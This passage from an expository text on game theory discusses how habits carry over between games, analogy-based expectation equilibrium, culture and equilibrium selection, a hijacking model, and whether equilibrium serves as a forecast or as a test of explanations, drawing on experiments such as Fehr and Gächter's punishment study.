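Peysakhovich and Rand report some indirect support. Their participants answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of mould doubles every day and takes 12 days to cover a loaf, and participants had to say when it covered half. The answer is 11 days, but many people say 6. The earlier environment clearly affected the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but its effect on the 31 who got all three right was not statistically significant.

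Direct tests have supported the hypothesis less. Peysakhovich and Rand themselves cite three studies that found no effect from pushing people towards intuition. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments with about 3,600 people, who had to decide how much to contribute to a group either within ten seconds or only after ten seconds. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by less than half a percentage point. Among people who obeyed the time limit, those who had to decide quickly contributed about 10 percentage points more, but this comparison is unreliable because people who manage to decide quickly may differ from those who don't.

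Medda and colleagues summarise a similar test that Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni ran in India. Time pressure made no difference to people who were new to such experiments. Experienced people cooperated more than new ones, but only under time pressure. In a similar American study, experience reduced cooperation. These results fit the idea that people's quick responses reflect whatever they are used to. They don't support the stronger claim that intuition favours cooperation in general, but the evidence that habits carry over doesn't depend on that claim.

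### Playing two games side by side

Most people are in several games at once. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) had Michigan students play two games at the same time, each with a different partner, for at least 200 rounds. Two of the games had these payoffs.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Alternation game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 7 each | 7 each |
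| **One cooperates, the other defects** | 2 and 10 | 4 and 14 |
| **Both defect** | 4 each | 5 each |
| **They take turns defecting** | 6 each on average | 9 each on average |

Taking turns is the best arrangement in the alternation game but is worse than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet students who played both games were more likely to take turns in the prisoner's dilemma than students who played only the prisoner's dilemma. Taking turns can still be an equilibrium of the long prisoner's dilemma, since either player could defect from then on if the other broke the pattern. The habit from the alternation game therefore led these students towards an equilibrium that gives each of them 1 less per round, on average, than cooperation.

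Bednar and colleagues found that games with less varied play influenced games with more varied play more than the other way round. They measured this variety by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of rounds that end in each of the four possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 if every round ends the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. In another of their games, where one action was plainly best for both players, entropy never exceeded 0.04 for any pair, and students took 0.62 seconds per decision. People seem to carry habits from situations they find easy into ones they find hard.

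*Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (2018) used a design that shows more clearly which game influences the other. People played one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one partner while continuing the old game with the other. Those who switched between a prisoner's dilemma and an alternation game tended to use their old strategy in the new game.

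People can also carry over a skill. David Cooper and John Kagel studied a game in which one player's action can reveal private information to another, much as a firm's prices may reveal its costs to a possible competitor. They let play settle on an equilibrium in which the action revealed nothing, then changed the payoffs so that the action revealed the information in every equilibrium. Experienced players behaved more strategically in the new game than beginners. Fictitious play cannot explain this, because how people had played the old game was no guide to the new one. Some players had apparently learned to anticipate how others would interpret their actions.

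Other experiments have found no carry-over. John Duffy and Dietmar Fehr had people play a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing, anonymous partners. Groups that had reached the better equilibrium in the stag hunt did not go on to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation could have been an equilibrium there too. A history of defection in the prisoner's dilemma did not keep groups from reaching the better equilibrium in the stag hunt either. Duffy and Fehr conclude that the payoffs of the new game may matter more than precedent.

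### Treating two games as one

Someone who draws on experience from several situations has to decide which of them belong together. Philippe Jehiel built an equilibrium concept on this in 2005. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, each player sorts the situations in which others act into groups, called analogy classes. The player expects the same behaviour throughout a class, and this expectation equals the true average for the class. Each player then chooses a best response to these expectations. If situation g occurs with frequency w(g), and the other player takes action a in it with probability σ(a | g), the expectation for a class C is

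β(a | C) = Σ w(g) σ(a | g) / Σ w(g),

where both sums cover the situations in C. If every situation has a class of its own, this is just Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose that half of Bruce and Sheila's jobs are urgent and half are routine. Bruce has the usual stag hunt payoffs in both: 5 if they both work hard, 0 if only he does, and 3 if he slacks. Whatever Bruce does, Sheila does better by working hard on urgent jobs and slacking on routine ones.

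If Bruce puts all jobs in one class, he expects Sheila to work hard half the time. Working hard then seems worth 2.5 to him, so he slacks on every job and gets 3. On urgent jobs this is not a Nash equilibrium, because he would gain 2 by working hard too. But it is stable, because however many jobs they do, his records will show that she works hard half the time, and he always gets 3, so he sees no sign of a mistake. If he kept separate records for the two kinds of job, he would average 4.

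If 70 per cent of jobs are urgent, Bruce expects hard work 70 per cent of the time, so he works hard on every job and gets nothing from the routine ones. He averages 3.5, when he could have averaged 4.4.

People can treat two games as one and still act differently in each. Bednar and colleagues note that Jehiel's players lump together beliefs rather than actions. If half the jobs are urgent and joint success on those pays 7, Bruce expects 3.5 from hard work on urgent jobs and 2.5 from hard work on routine ones. He correctly works hard only on the urgent jobs, although his expectations about both kinds are wrong.

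In a self-confirming equilibrium, people lack the evidence that would correct their beliefs, whereas Bruce has that evidence but doesn't separate it by kind of job. Lumping jobs together is probably sensible for a newcomer who has seen only three or four, since so few cases of each kind would reveal little. It becomes a serious mistake only if he is still doing it years later.

Steffen Huck, Jehiel and Tom Rutter tested the idea with people who played one of two games in each round. In conditions where players learned only how opponents had behaved on average across both games, their choices supported Jehiel's concept. This is good evidence about people who receive only combined information, but weaker evidence about people who could separate it by game themselves.

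### Culture as a way of choosing an equilibrium

People from the same society tend to bring similar expectations, which can help them coordinate in games with several equilibria. In a 1992 essay, Myerson distinguishes two ways culture can matter. It can change the payoffs by influencing how much people value material outcomes, and it can make everybody expect a particular one of a game's many equilibria. Myerson thinks of culture mainly in the second way.

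His example is a pair of suspects whom the police arrest repeatedly. Each time, a confession shortens the confessor's sentence by one day but adds five days to the other's. If the longest sentence is six days, each serves one day if both stay silent and five if both confess. Staying silent can be an equilibrium if each would answer a confession by confessing at every later arrest. Confessing would then save a suspect one day now but raise each later sentence from one day to five, so even suspects who give the next arrest only a fifth of the weight of this one have reason to stay silent.

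Confessing every time is also an equilibrium. So is staying silent when innocent and confessing when guilty, provided that both suspects always know whether they are guilty and are often innocent. The payoffs are the same in all three cases. Which pattern arises may depend on whether the suspects see themselves as comrades or rivals. Myerson suggests that much of the public's faith in the legal system may rest on a belief that suspects will stay silent when innocent and confess when guilty.

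According to Andreozzi, Binmore similarly expects inexperienced people in the 15 societies to begin with whichever equilibrium their own society uses in its repeated dealings, even if the experimenter's game is played only once. This explains how the Au and Gnau could refuse generous offers and students could refuse low ones without either group caring more about fairness. But the dictators in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment had no equilibrium to coordinate on, and their experience still changed how much they gave, so culture probably also works through people's preferences.

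### Half an hour in September 2001

People can also very quickly abandon a rule brought from other situations, as the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93 did on September 11, 2001. Official training had set the rule that crews should comply with hijackers, land as soon as possible and leave the rest to the security forces, while passengers sat quietly.

Fudenberg and Levine model hijacking as a game between passengers and two types of hijacker. Mild hijackers eventually release the passengers, while severe ones may kill them. Passengers don't know which type they face.

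| | Passengers | Mild hijackers | Severe hijackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No hijacking** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hijacking, passengers comply** | −1 if mild, −3 if severe | 1 | 1 |
| **Hijacking, passengers fight** | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Fighting gives the passengers an average payoff of −2 because the plane may crash. If s is the share of severe hijackers, complying gives them an average of −(1 − s) − 3s, or −1 − 2s. Passengers should therefore fight only if s is above a half, the threshold mentioned earlier.

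When all hijackers are mild, hijacking followed by compliance is a subgame perfect equilibrium. In another Nash equilibrium, passengers plan to fight and nobody hijacks a plane, but this relies on a threat that passengers would not want to carry out. If three-quarters of hijackers are severe, complying is worth −2.5 to passengers, and they do better to fight. Hijacking followed by compliance is no longer an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, hijackers stay at home, and passengers would fight at least half the time if a plane were hijacked.

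Hijackers seized Flight 93 about 42 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. It took only 29 minutes and a few dozen phone calls for the passengers and crew to switch from complying to fighting. None of them had been in this situation before, and they knew about the new kind of hijacking only second-hand.

They could change so fast because they understood why the old rule had worked. Complying makes sense when hijackers want something the authorities can give them. They also had little reason to think their hijacking was unrelated to the others, since at the 1990s rate the chance of an unrelated hijacking beginning in any given hour was about one in 500.

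The passengers' resistance on the plane was a best response but not yet an equilibrium, since the hijackers had presumably counted on compliance. Fudenberg and Levine say that there have been very few hijackings since, and that passengers have always resisted. This matches the new equilibrium, although locked cockpit doors and stricter searches must also have deterred hijackers.

### When imported beliefs help

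Beliefs from other situations help people reach equilibrium when a game has several equilibria and everyone brings the same belief about which to play. In the team of ten, each worker had to be about 94.5 per cent sure that any given colleague would work hard before doing the same made sense, and strangers are unlikely to trust each other that much. Roberto Weber got large groups to coordinate in a game of this kind by starting with small groups, where coordination is easier, and adding people who knew the group's history. A tenth worker who has watched nine others work hard every week has good reason to be that confident.

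Practice in an easier game can have the same effect. Bednar and colleagues describe an experiment by Timothy Cason, Anya Savikhin and Roman Sheremeta in which people first played a game where pay depended on the group's median effort, so one person's low effort could do little harm. Cooperation carried over to a second game, where pay depended on the lowest effort. It did not carry over when people played both games at once, perhaps because they had not yet learned anything they could apply to the other game.

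The same beliefs keep people from equilibrium when they suit a different game and people see little evidence in the new one that they are mistaken. Once low offers have become rare in the ultimatum game, responders lose almost nothing by keeping the habit of refusing them, and Bruce gets his steady 3 whether or not he sorts his jobs. People who bring different beliefs can also fail to coordinate, as Schelling's native and tourist do when they try to meet in New York, even if each has a rule that works well at home.

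Predicting how newcomers will behave therefore requires knowing both the payoffs of the new situation and which familiar situation they will take it for. A manager who moves a team from shared bonuses to individual ones should expect people to keep helping each other for a while. They will probably stop sooner if they can see what they lose by helping, and sooner still if they only helped because of the shared bonus.

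## Equilibrium as a test of an explanation, not a forecast

To forecast what a new team will do, a manager needs to know what its members expect, and an equilibrium alone doesn't supply that. Some theorists compute equilibria without expecting anyone to play them. They use them to test a plan or an explanation, which is incomplete if it works only as long as somebody keeps acting against their own interests.

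*Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) compares economic models with an architect's scale model of a town square. The scale model might show an existing square or propose a new one, or the architect might only be checking that the buildings fit. Nobody can tell which by looking at it. A game's purpose is just as hard to tell from the game alone, and readers who mistake a check for a forecast will judge it by the wrong standard. Theorists who use equilibrium as a check also disagree about what they are checking.

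### Faulty rules or faulty people

In his 1999 history of Nash equilibrium, Myerson accepts that experiments regularly find people to be inconsistent and foolish. Economists often justify assuming perfect rationality anyway on the grounds that nobody has a reliable and workable theory of foolishness, and that people act less foolishly in the long run when the stakes are high. Myerson finds a third reason more compelling, which is that social scientists have to evaluate institutions and proposals for reforming them.

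Suppose an analyst models a bonus scheme and finds that the workers end up badly off. If the workers in the model misunderstand the scheme, the finding could support changing the scheme or training them. If they understand it perfectly, training won't help, so the problem must lie in the scheme.

This reasoning leads to Nash equilibrium. If the behaviour in the model is not an equilibrium, teaching at least one person to act differently would help that person without any change in the rules. Myerson adds that this makes equilibrium a useful basis for analysing institutions, but not the only one.

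A scheme that puts two workers in a prisoner's dilemma fails this check, because both end up worse off than they could be even though neither has made a mistake. Passing the check is less conclusive than failing it. In the team of ten, for example, everyone working hard is an equilibrium, but a few slips are enough to make hard work no longer worthwhile. Training is unlikely to eliminate every slip, so it seems fair to fault a scheme that breaks down when a few occur. An analyst who cares about real workers should therefore repeat the check on the assumption that people make mistakes.

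### Answering critics with a series of models

In his 1992 essay, Myerson describes models as steps in a dialogue. A theorist proposes a simple game, a critic names something it leaves out, and the theorist builds another game to see whether the omission matters. Myerson prefers several simple models, each showing the effect of one or two factors, to one complicated model that includes everything.

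His example comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Payoffs are in dollars, with Bruce's first.

| | Sheila: A | Sheila: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bruce: C** | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |
| **Bruce: D** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In equilibrium, Bruce chooses C one time in six and Sheila chooses A half the time. Tullock objected that people dislike risk. If Sheila chooses A half the time, C is a coin toss for $5 and D is a coin toss for $1, so a cautious Bruce would always choose D.

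Myerson answers that Tullock's objection is a reason to build a second model rather than to reject game theory. Suppose losing $5 feels eleven times as bad as losing $1, while the other payoffs are valued at their dollar amounts. In the new equilibrium, Sheila chooses A two-thirds of the time and Bruce chooses C one-ninth of the time. Their caution changes the proportions, but each still has to be unpredictable to the other.

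A third model, which follows an idea of John Harsanyi's, addresses the possible objection that people don't decide such things by tossing coins. Each player has some small private reason to prefer one action, such as a passing mood, and so has a definite best choice. The other player can't see the reason and so still can't predict the choice, which looks random from outside.

None of these models would predict very well what Bruce does next, but they show which criticisms change the conclusion. The theorist has difficulty answering a critic who says that the players are inconsistent, or that they understand less about the game than the theorist does, because game theory assumes otherwise. Inconsistency and limited understanding are both common among newcomers. Myerson would still start with rational players, because a social scientist who may appeal to inconsistency and ignorance whenever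 convenient can explain almost anything.

### A standard of consistency for stories

*Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) describes game theory as an abstract inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not an attempt to predict behaviour. In Rubinstein's view, a good model represents the situation as the people in it perceive it, which may differ from the physical facts. For example, two colleagues who will retire in thirty years might never think about their last day together. A game without an end could then describe their reasoning better than one that ends after exactly 1,500 weeks.

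Rubinstein also thinks that an equilibrium sets out an argument for the players' choices as well as their plans of action. In the centipede game, Bruce's subgame perfect strategy is to stop on turn 1, and to stop on turn 3 if the game gets that far. He doesn't need the second part as a plan, since he never expects to reach turn 3, but it is part of his reason for stopping on turn 1. He stops then because he expects that Sheila would stop on turn 2, and she would do so because she expects him to stop on turn 3.

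Rubinstein (2026) goes further in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, saying that the only view of economic theory he now feels comfortable with is that a model is a story. For years he justified theory as a way of clarifying concepts, but he sees little of that in current work. In a model, the game is the beginning of the story, an outcome is a possible ending, and the solution concept is the standard for whether the ending fits the beginning. In his view, a story doesn't have to predict anything or survive any test, and readers should ask whether it is interesting, original and relevant.

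He illustrates this with a joke about his own profession, adapted from a story by Anton Chekhov. An employer owes wages to Yulia, his children's governess, and has 17 pretexts, each for deducting one ruble. He raises them one at a time, and each time Yulia can accept the deduction or quit with the pay she has left. Quitting would cost her the equivalent of 8.5 rubles, and losing her would cost him 100.

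The employer reasons backwards. With eight or fewer pretexts left, Yulia would rather lose all the remaining rubles than quit, so he would use every one. With nine left, agreeing to the next deduction would eventually cost her nine rubles, so she would quit if he asked for it, and he would stop there. If he starts with 17 pretexts, she should agree to eight deductions, because he will stop when nine are left and she would rather lose eight rubles than quit. If he starts with 18, she would have to agree to nine deductions before he stopped, so she would quit at the first, and he wouldn't dare raise it.

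The employer, pleased that there are 17, asks for the first ruble. Yulia refuses and leaves with a suitcase she had already packed. His calculation correctly shows what two such reasoners would do, but he loses 100 rubles by treating it as a forecast of what Yulia would do.

Rubinstein's view is hard to refute, partly because it requires little of a model. A story about a bonus scheme may be consistent and original even if no firm has ever used such a scheme. That doesn't matter much to a theorist exploring ideas, but Myerson's reformer also needs to know whether the story describes the institution to be reformed.

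### Prediction and criticism

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, explain more exactly how a theory can be useful without predicting. Suppose a government plans a $1 tax on a product that sells a million units a year, and expects to raise $1 million. An economist who points out that people will probably buy less has found a flaw in the calculation, even if she can't say how much less.

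Theorists can usually model the same situation in several reasonable ways. According to Gilboa and colleagues, they can use a theory to predict an outcome if the outcome follows in every acceptable model, and to criticize an argument if its conclusion follows in only some of them or in none.

| The conclusion follows in | What the theory provides |
|---|---|
| **Every acceptable model** | A prediction |
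| **Some acceptable models** | A criticism: the argument needs an assumption that it may not have stated |
| **No acceptable model** | A stronger criticism: the argument conflicts with the theory |

In the ultimatum game, the responder may care only about money or also about fairness. Both assumptions are reasonable, so game theory doesn't predict what she will do. It still gives us grounds to criticize someone who confidently predicts that she will accept without stating the assumption that she cares only about money.

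Gilboa and colleagues leave the question of which models are acceptable to common sense and to what a profession is willing to take seriously. They also prove that checking every model can be extremely hard for a computer because there are so many ways to match people with roles. For example, ten people can fill ten roles in more than 3.6 million ways. Saying that no reasonable model supports an argument is therefore a strong claim, which may be impossible to check when the theory is complicated.

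### Who pays to punish free riders?

People often say that members of a group contribute to a common fund because the others punish free riders. We can check this explanation by writing it as a game.

Four people each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 on every token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. If one of them, Bruce, keeps his tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, he ends up with 44 and they end up with 24 each.

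Everyone then sees what the others contributed and can spend up to 2 tokens on punishment. Each token spent takes 3 from the person punished. If the other three all spend 2 on Bruce, he loses 18 and ends up with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

Suppose everyone plans to contribute 20 tokens and to spend 2 on punishing anyone who doesn't. This is a Nash equilibrium, even in a single round. Bruce would save 12 tokens by free riding but lose 18 in punishment. The others lose nothing by planning to punish him, because nobody free rides and they never have to do it. So the explanation passes if the test is Nash equilibrium.

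But suppose Bruce free rides in the last round anyway. Sheila can spend 2 tokens to punish him, but his contribution is already lost and they won't play again. If she cares only about her own tokens, she will keep them, and so will the other two. Bruce can work this out, so the threat does not deter him. The plan is therefore not subgame perfect.

If the players know which round is last, backward induction extends this result to every earlier round, so in the subgame perfect equilibrium nobody ever contributes or punishes.

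If people contribute because the others punish free riders, we therefore still have to explain why anyone punishes. Punishing is itself a contribution to the group, and each member would prefer that somebody else do it.

One possible answer is that the game has no known end. Suppose the members go back to contributing after they punish a free rider, but stop contributing for good if anyone refuses to pay their share of the punishment. By spending 2 tokens now, Sheila keeps a gain of 12 in every later round. That is worth it if

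12δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/7.

Without punishment, the group could only threaten to stop contributing after someone free rides. Bruce would gain 12 now by free riding but lose 12 in every later round, so he would keep contributing only if δ were at least 1/2. With punishment, much less patient people can cooperate.

Another possible answer is that people want free riders to suffer. Suppose Sheila gets satisfaction worth v tokens for every token that a free rider loses. Spending one token then gives her 3v, so she punishes if v is above one-third. If all three other players feel this way, they will punish Bruce even in the last round, so he does better by contributing.

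| Model | Would anyone punish in the last round? | Can punishment sustain contributions? |
|---|---|---|
| **Members care only about tokens, and know when the game ends** | No | No |
| **Members care only about tokens, and the game has no known end** | There is no known last round | Yes, if δ is at least 1/7 |
| **Members will pay a token to take three from a free rider** | Yes | Yes, even in a single round |

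The conclusion that the group will contribute follows in some reasonable models but not all. In Gilboa and colleagues' terms, the theory is useful for criticizing explanations rather than predicting whether the group will contribute. We can use it to criticize anyone who cites punishment without explaining why people would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off.

### People punish anyway

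In 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment with the same numbers except for the price of punishment. Groups played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew the number of rounds in advance. Many people paid to punish free riders, even in groups whose members changed every round, where a punisher could hardly hope to benefit later. The less someone contributed compared with the others, the more heavily the others fined them. Contributions were much higher with punishment than without it. In groups that stayed together, they rose almost to the maximum with punishment and fell to low levels without it.

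The first model would have been badly wrong as a forecast. The second can't be the whole explanation, because people punished even though they knew when the game would end. But the exercise was useful as a check on the explanation. It showed that somebody had to be willing to spend tokens on punishment without gaining any from it, and many people turned out to be willing.

The experiment also changed the purpose of the check. Gilboa and colleagues (2022) point out that the same check can test either a claim or the theory, depending on which economists trust more. A conflict between the two counts against the claim if the claim is only a guess. But if it is a well-established fact, the theory is in doubt, and theorists have to find a reasonable model that allows it. After 2000, the willingness to punish was a fact that models had to accommodate.

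The third model does so, but that doesn't prove it is right. Gilboa and colleagues compare two ways of interpreting such a conflict. In one example, someone who left a $50 concert ticket at home refuses to buy another because they don't want to pay twice. Economists usually call this a mistake, since the first $50 is gone either way. When a responder in the ultimatum game turns down money, economists are more likely to say that the model misdescribed her preferences. The theory doesn't determine which interpretation is right in either case.

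Gilboa and colleagues suggest distinguishing them by asking whether the person would change their mind after hearing the economist's argument, without learning any new facts. We could explain to Sheila that punishing Bruce in the last round will not earn her any tokens. If she still wants to punish him, she probably has a preference that the first model left out. If she keeps her tokens, she may have been following a habit from relationships that have no known end. In that case, the second model helps explain where the habit came from, but not why it was a good choice in the experiment.

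### What passing and failing are worth

Critics object that almost any explanation passes the test if people meet often enough. The folk theorem implies this, and the prisoners with their dials illustrate it. In the common fund, if players are patient enough and the game has no known end, similar threats can support a norm of contributing exactly 7 tokens, or one in which Sheila and two others contribute everything while Bruce contributes nothing. The economist Robert Wilson warned in 1985 that it was "too easy" to explain behaviour as an attempt to build a reputation, and saw such models more as checks of consistency than as explanations of what people do.

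Gilboa and colleagues mention that many theorists now see the more exotic folk theorems as bad news, because a model that allows groups to achieve seemingly impossible things has probably left something out.

That objection seems right, so we learn little about a long relationship from the fact that an explanation passes the test. We can learn more from the conditions it must meet to pass. The punishment story requires members to see who contributed, agree on what counts as free riding, and expect the group to continue. If contributions are anonymous, nobody can single out Bruce for punishment, and the story fails however patient everyone is. An analyst can check whether a real group meets these conditions.

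A behaviour that fails this test may still occur. The punishment Fehr and Gächter observed fails it if players are assumed to be selfish, and so does the early cooperation common in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Defenders of this use of equilibrium can accept this, since they claim only to have found a gap in an argument. But their audience may mistake that claim for a forecast. A manager who learns that peer pressure "is not an equilibrium" might abolish an arrangement that works well.

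A failed test is therefore a reason to look for what keeps the behaviour going. The cause could be a preference, a habit, a false belief that nobody has tested, or too little time to learn. The test doesn't identify which, and the behaviour would respond differently to a change in the rules in each case.

### Why this test and not another?

Someone who explains contributions by habit might reasonably ask why that explanation has to fit a concept designed for people who choose the best action. We should favor a theory when it explains and predicts better than its rivals, and for first-time players several rivals have done better than Nash equilibrium. If theorists accept only explanations that fit an equilibrium, they may never collect the evidence that would support other explanations.

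One of Myerson's two replies is his worry that theorists who start by assuming ignorance and inconsistency can explain anything. This is a fair objection to vague appeals to irrationality, but a much weaker one to level-k or quantal response models, which give specific predictions that can be wrong.

His other reply concerns changes in the rules. Suppose an auction house collects sealed bids. Under one rule the winner pays their own bid, and under another the winner pays the second-highest bid. In both cases, bidders write a number on a piece of paper. A theory in which people respond only to what they see around them would predict the same bids under both rules, while a theory of incentives predicts different ones. If a painting is worth $100 to Sheila and she knows this, she should bid less than $100 under the first rule and exactly $100 under the second. Equilibrium is useful here because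 it takes account of consequences that bidders have not yet experienced. However, some bidders may well bid as they always have just after the rule changes.

Gilboa and colleagues add that economists are interested in equilibrium partly because people can learn what economists say about them. If a newspaper forecasts that a side street will be empty at rush hour, drivers will fill it. A forecast is likely to be wrong if believing it gives people a reason to defy it. This is close to Nash's own argument about ideal reasoners. It works best when forecasts are public and the people they describe pay attention to them, so it applies less well to newcomers in an office, who don't usually read theories about how newcomers behave.

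People who use game theory often give Nash equilibrium a more privileged place than the theory does. In *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008) separate the mathematics of the theory from the games that economists build with it. The mathematics provides several solution concepts but does not describe the world, and the story that accompanies a game helps to justify choosing one of them. They conclude that game theory is a set of tools for modelling different kinds and degrees of rationality, not a universal theory of rationality.

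In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The same payoffs could fit three different stories, each suited to a different solution concept. If the drivers are strangers who have never played before, nothing in the story gives them correct expectations about each other, and it may be better to ask which actions each could justify. If they live in a town where the same kind of encounter happens every Saturday, Nash equilibrium is a more natural choice. If one driver announces that he will never swerve, we should use subgame perfection to ask whether he would carry out the threat.

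It seems reasonable to ask first whether the behaviour an explanation describes is an equilibrium, but not to reject the explanation only because it isn't. Someone who explains behaviour by habit should instead say where the habit came from, how much people lose by following it in the new situation, and whether they will notice the loss.

### Can a model explain without predicting?

In *Models-As-Fables*, the political scientist James Johnson argues that political scientists actually use formal models for conceptual purposes, as we use fables, which do not become false if real animals behave differently from those in the story. Johnson rejects the usual account, in which a researcher derives a prediction from a model and tests it against data.

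His main example is a long debate about majority voting. Suppose Bruce, Sheila and Matt must choose between a park, a pool and a library.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bruce** | Park | Pool | Library |
| **Sheila** | Pool | Library | Park |
| **Matt** | Library | Park | Pool |

Two of the three prefer the park to the pool, two prefer the pool to the library, and two prefer the library to the park. Whatever the group chooses, a majority prefers something else. But if the rules require a vote between the park and the pool, then one between the winner and the library, the library wins when everyone votes for what they prefer. If the first vote is between the pool and the library, the park wins. The model shows how a rule about the order of votes can determine the result, but it doesn't predict what any real council will build. Johnson's moral is that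 small changes in institutions can have large effects.

*Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021), a reply to Johnson, accepts that models clarify concepts but argues that they must also predict to explain anything. They can do this by predicting what kind of result to expect under certain conditions. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes in this way without forecasting their dates. Similarly, the prisoner's dilemma predicts that two people with the preferences and choices it describes will reach an outcome that is worse for both than cooperating.

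The reply suggests that much of the dispute is about words, since it uses "prediction" for what Johnson calls a "moral." But they do disagree about whether formal models have empirical content, which Johnson denies. The reply describes models as accounts of mechanisms whose parts researchers can look for in the world, even when they can't forecast the outcome.

The reply seems more convincing on this point. To explain why a particular group contributes, the story about the common fund has to imply something about that group. For example, contributions should fall if members can no longer see who free rides, and people should stop punishing in a known last round if they punish only to protect later gains. Fehr and Gächter's experiment bears on the second prediction because that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Rubinstein can still say that his fables need not make such predictions, but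 then they don't explain why any particular group behaves as it does.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine hold theories to a higher standard, judging learning models by whether people change their behaviour in the way and at the speed the models imply. A theory that covers only where learning might end would not satisfy them. Their standard is the right one for anyone who has to act before people have finished learning. A manager introducing a bonus scheme can use an equilibrium to look for flaws in it beforehand, but needs evidence about similar workers to know what the staff will do in the first month.
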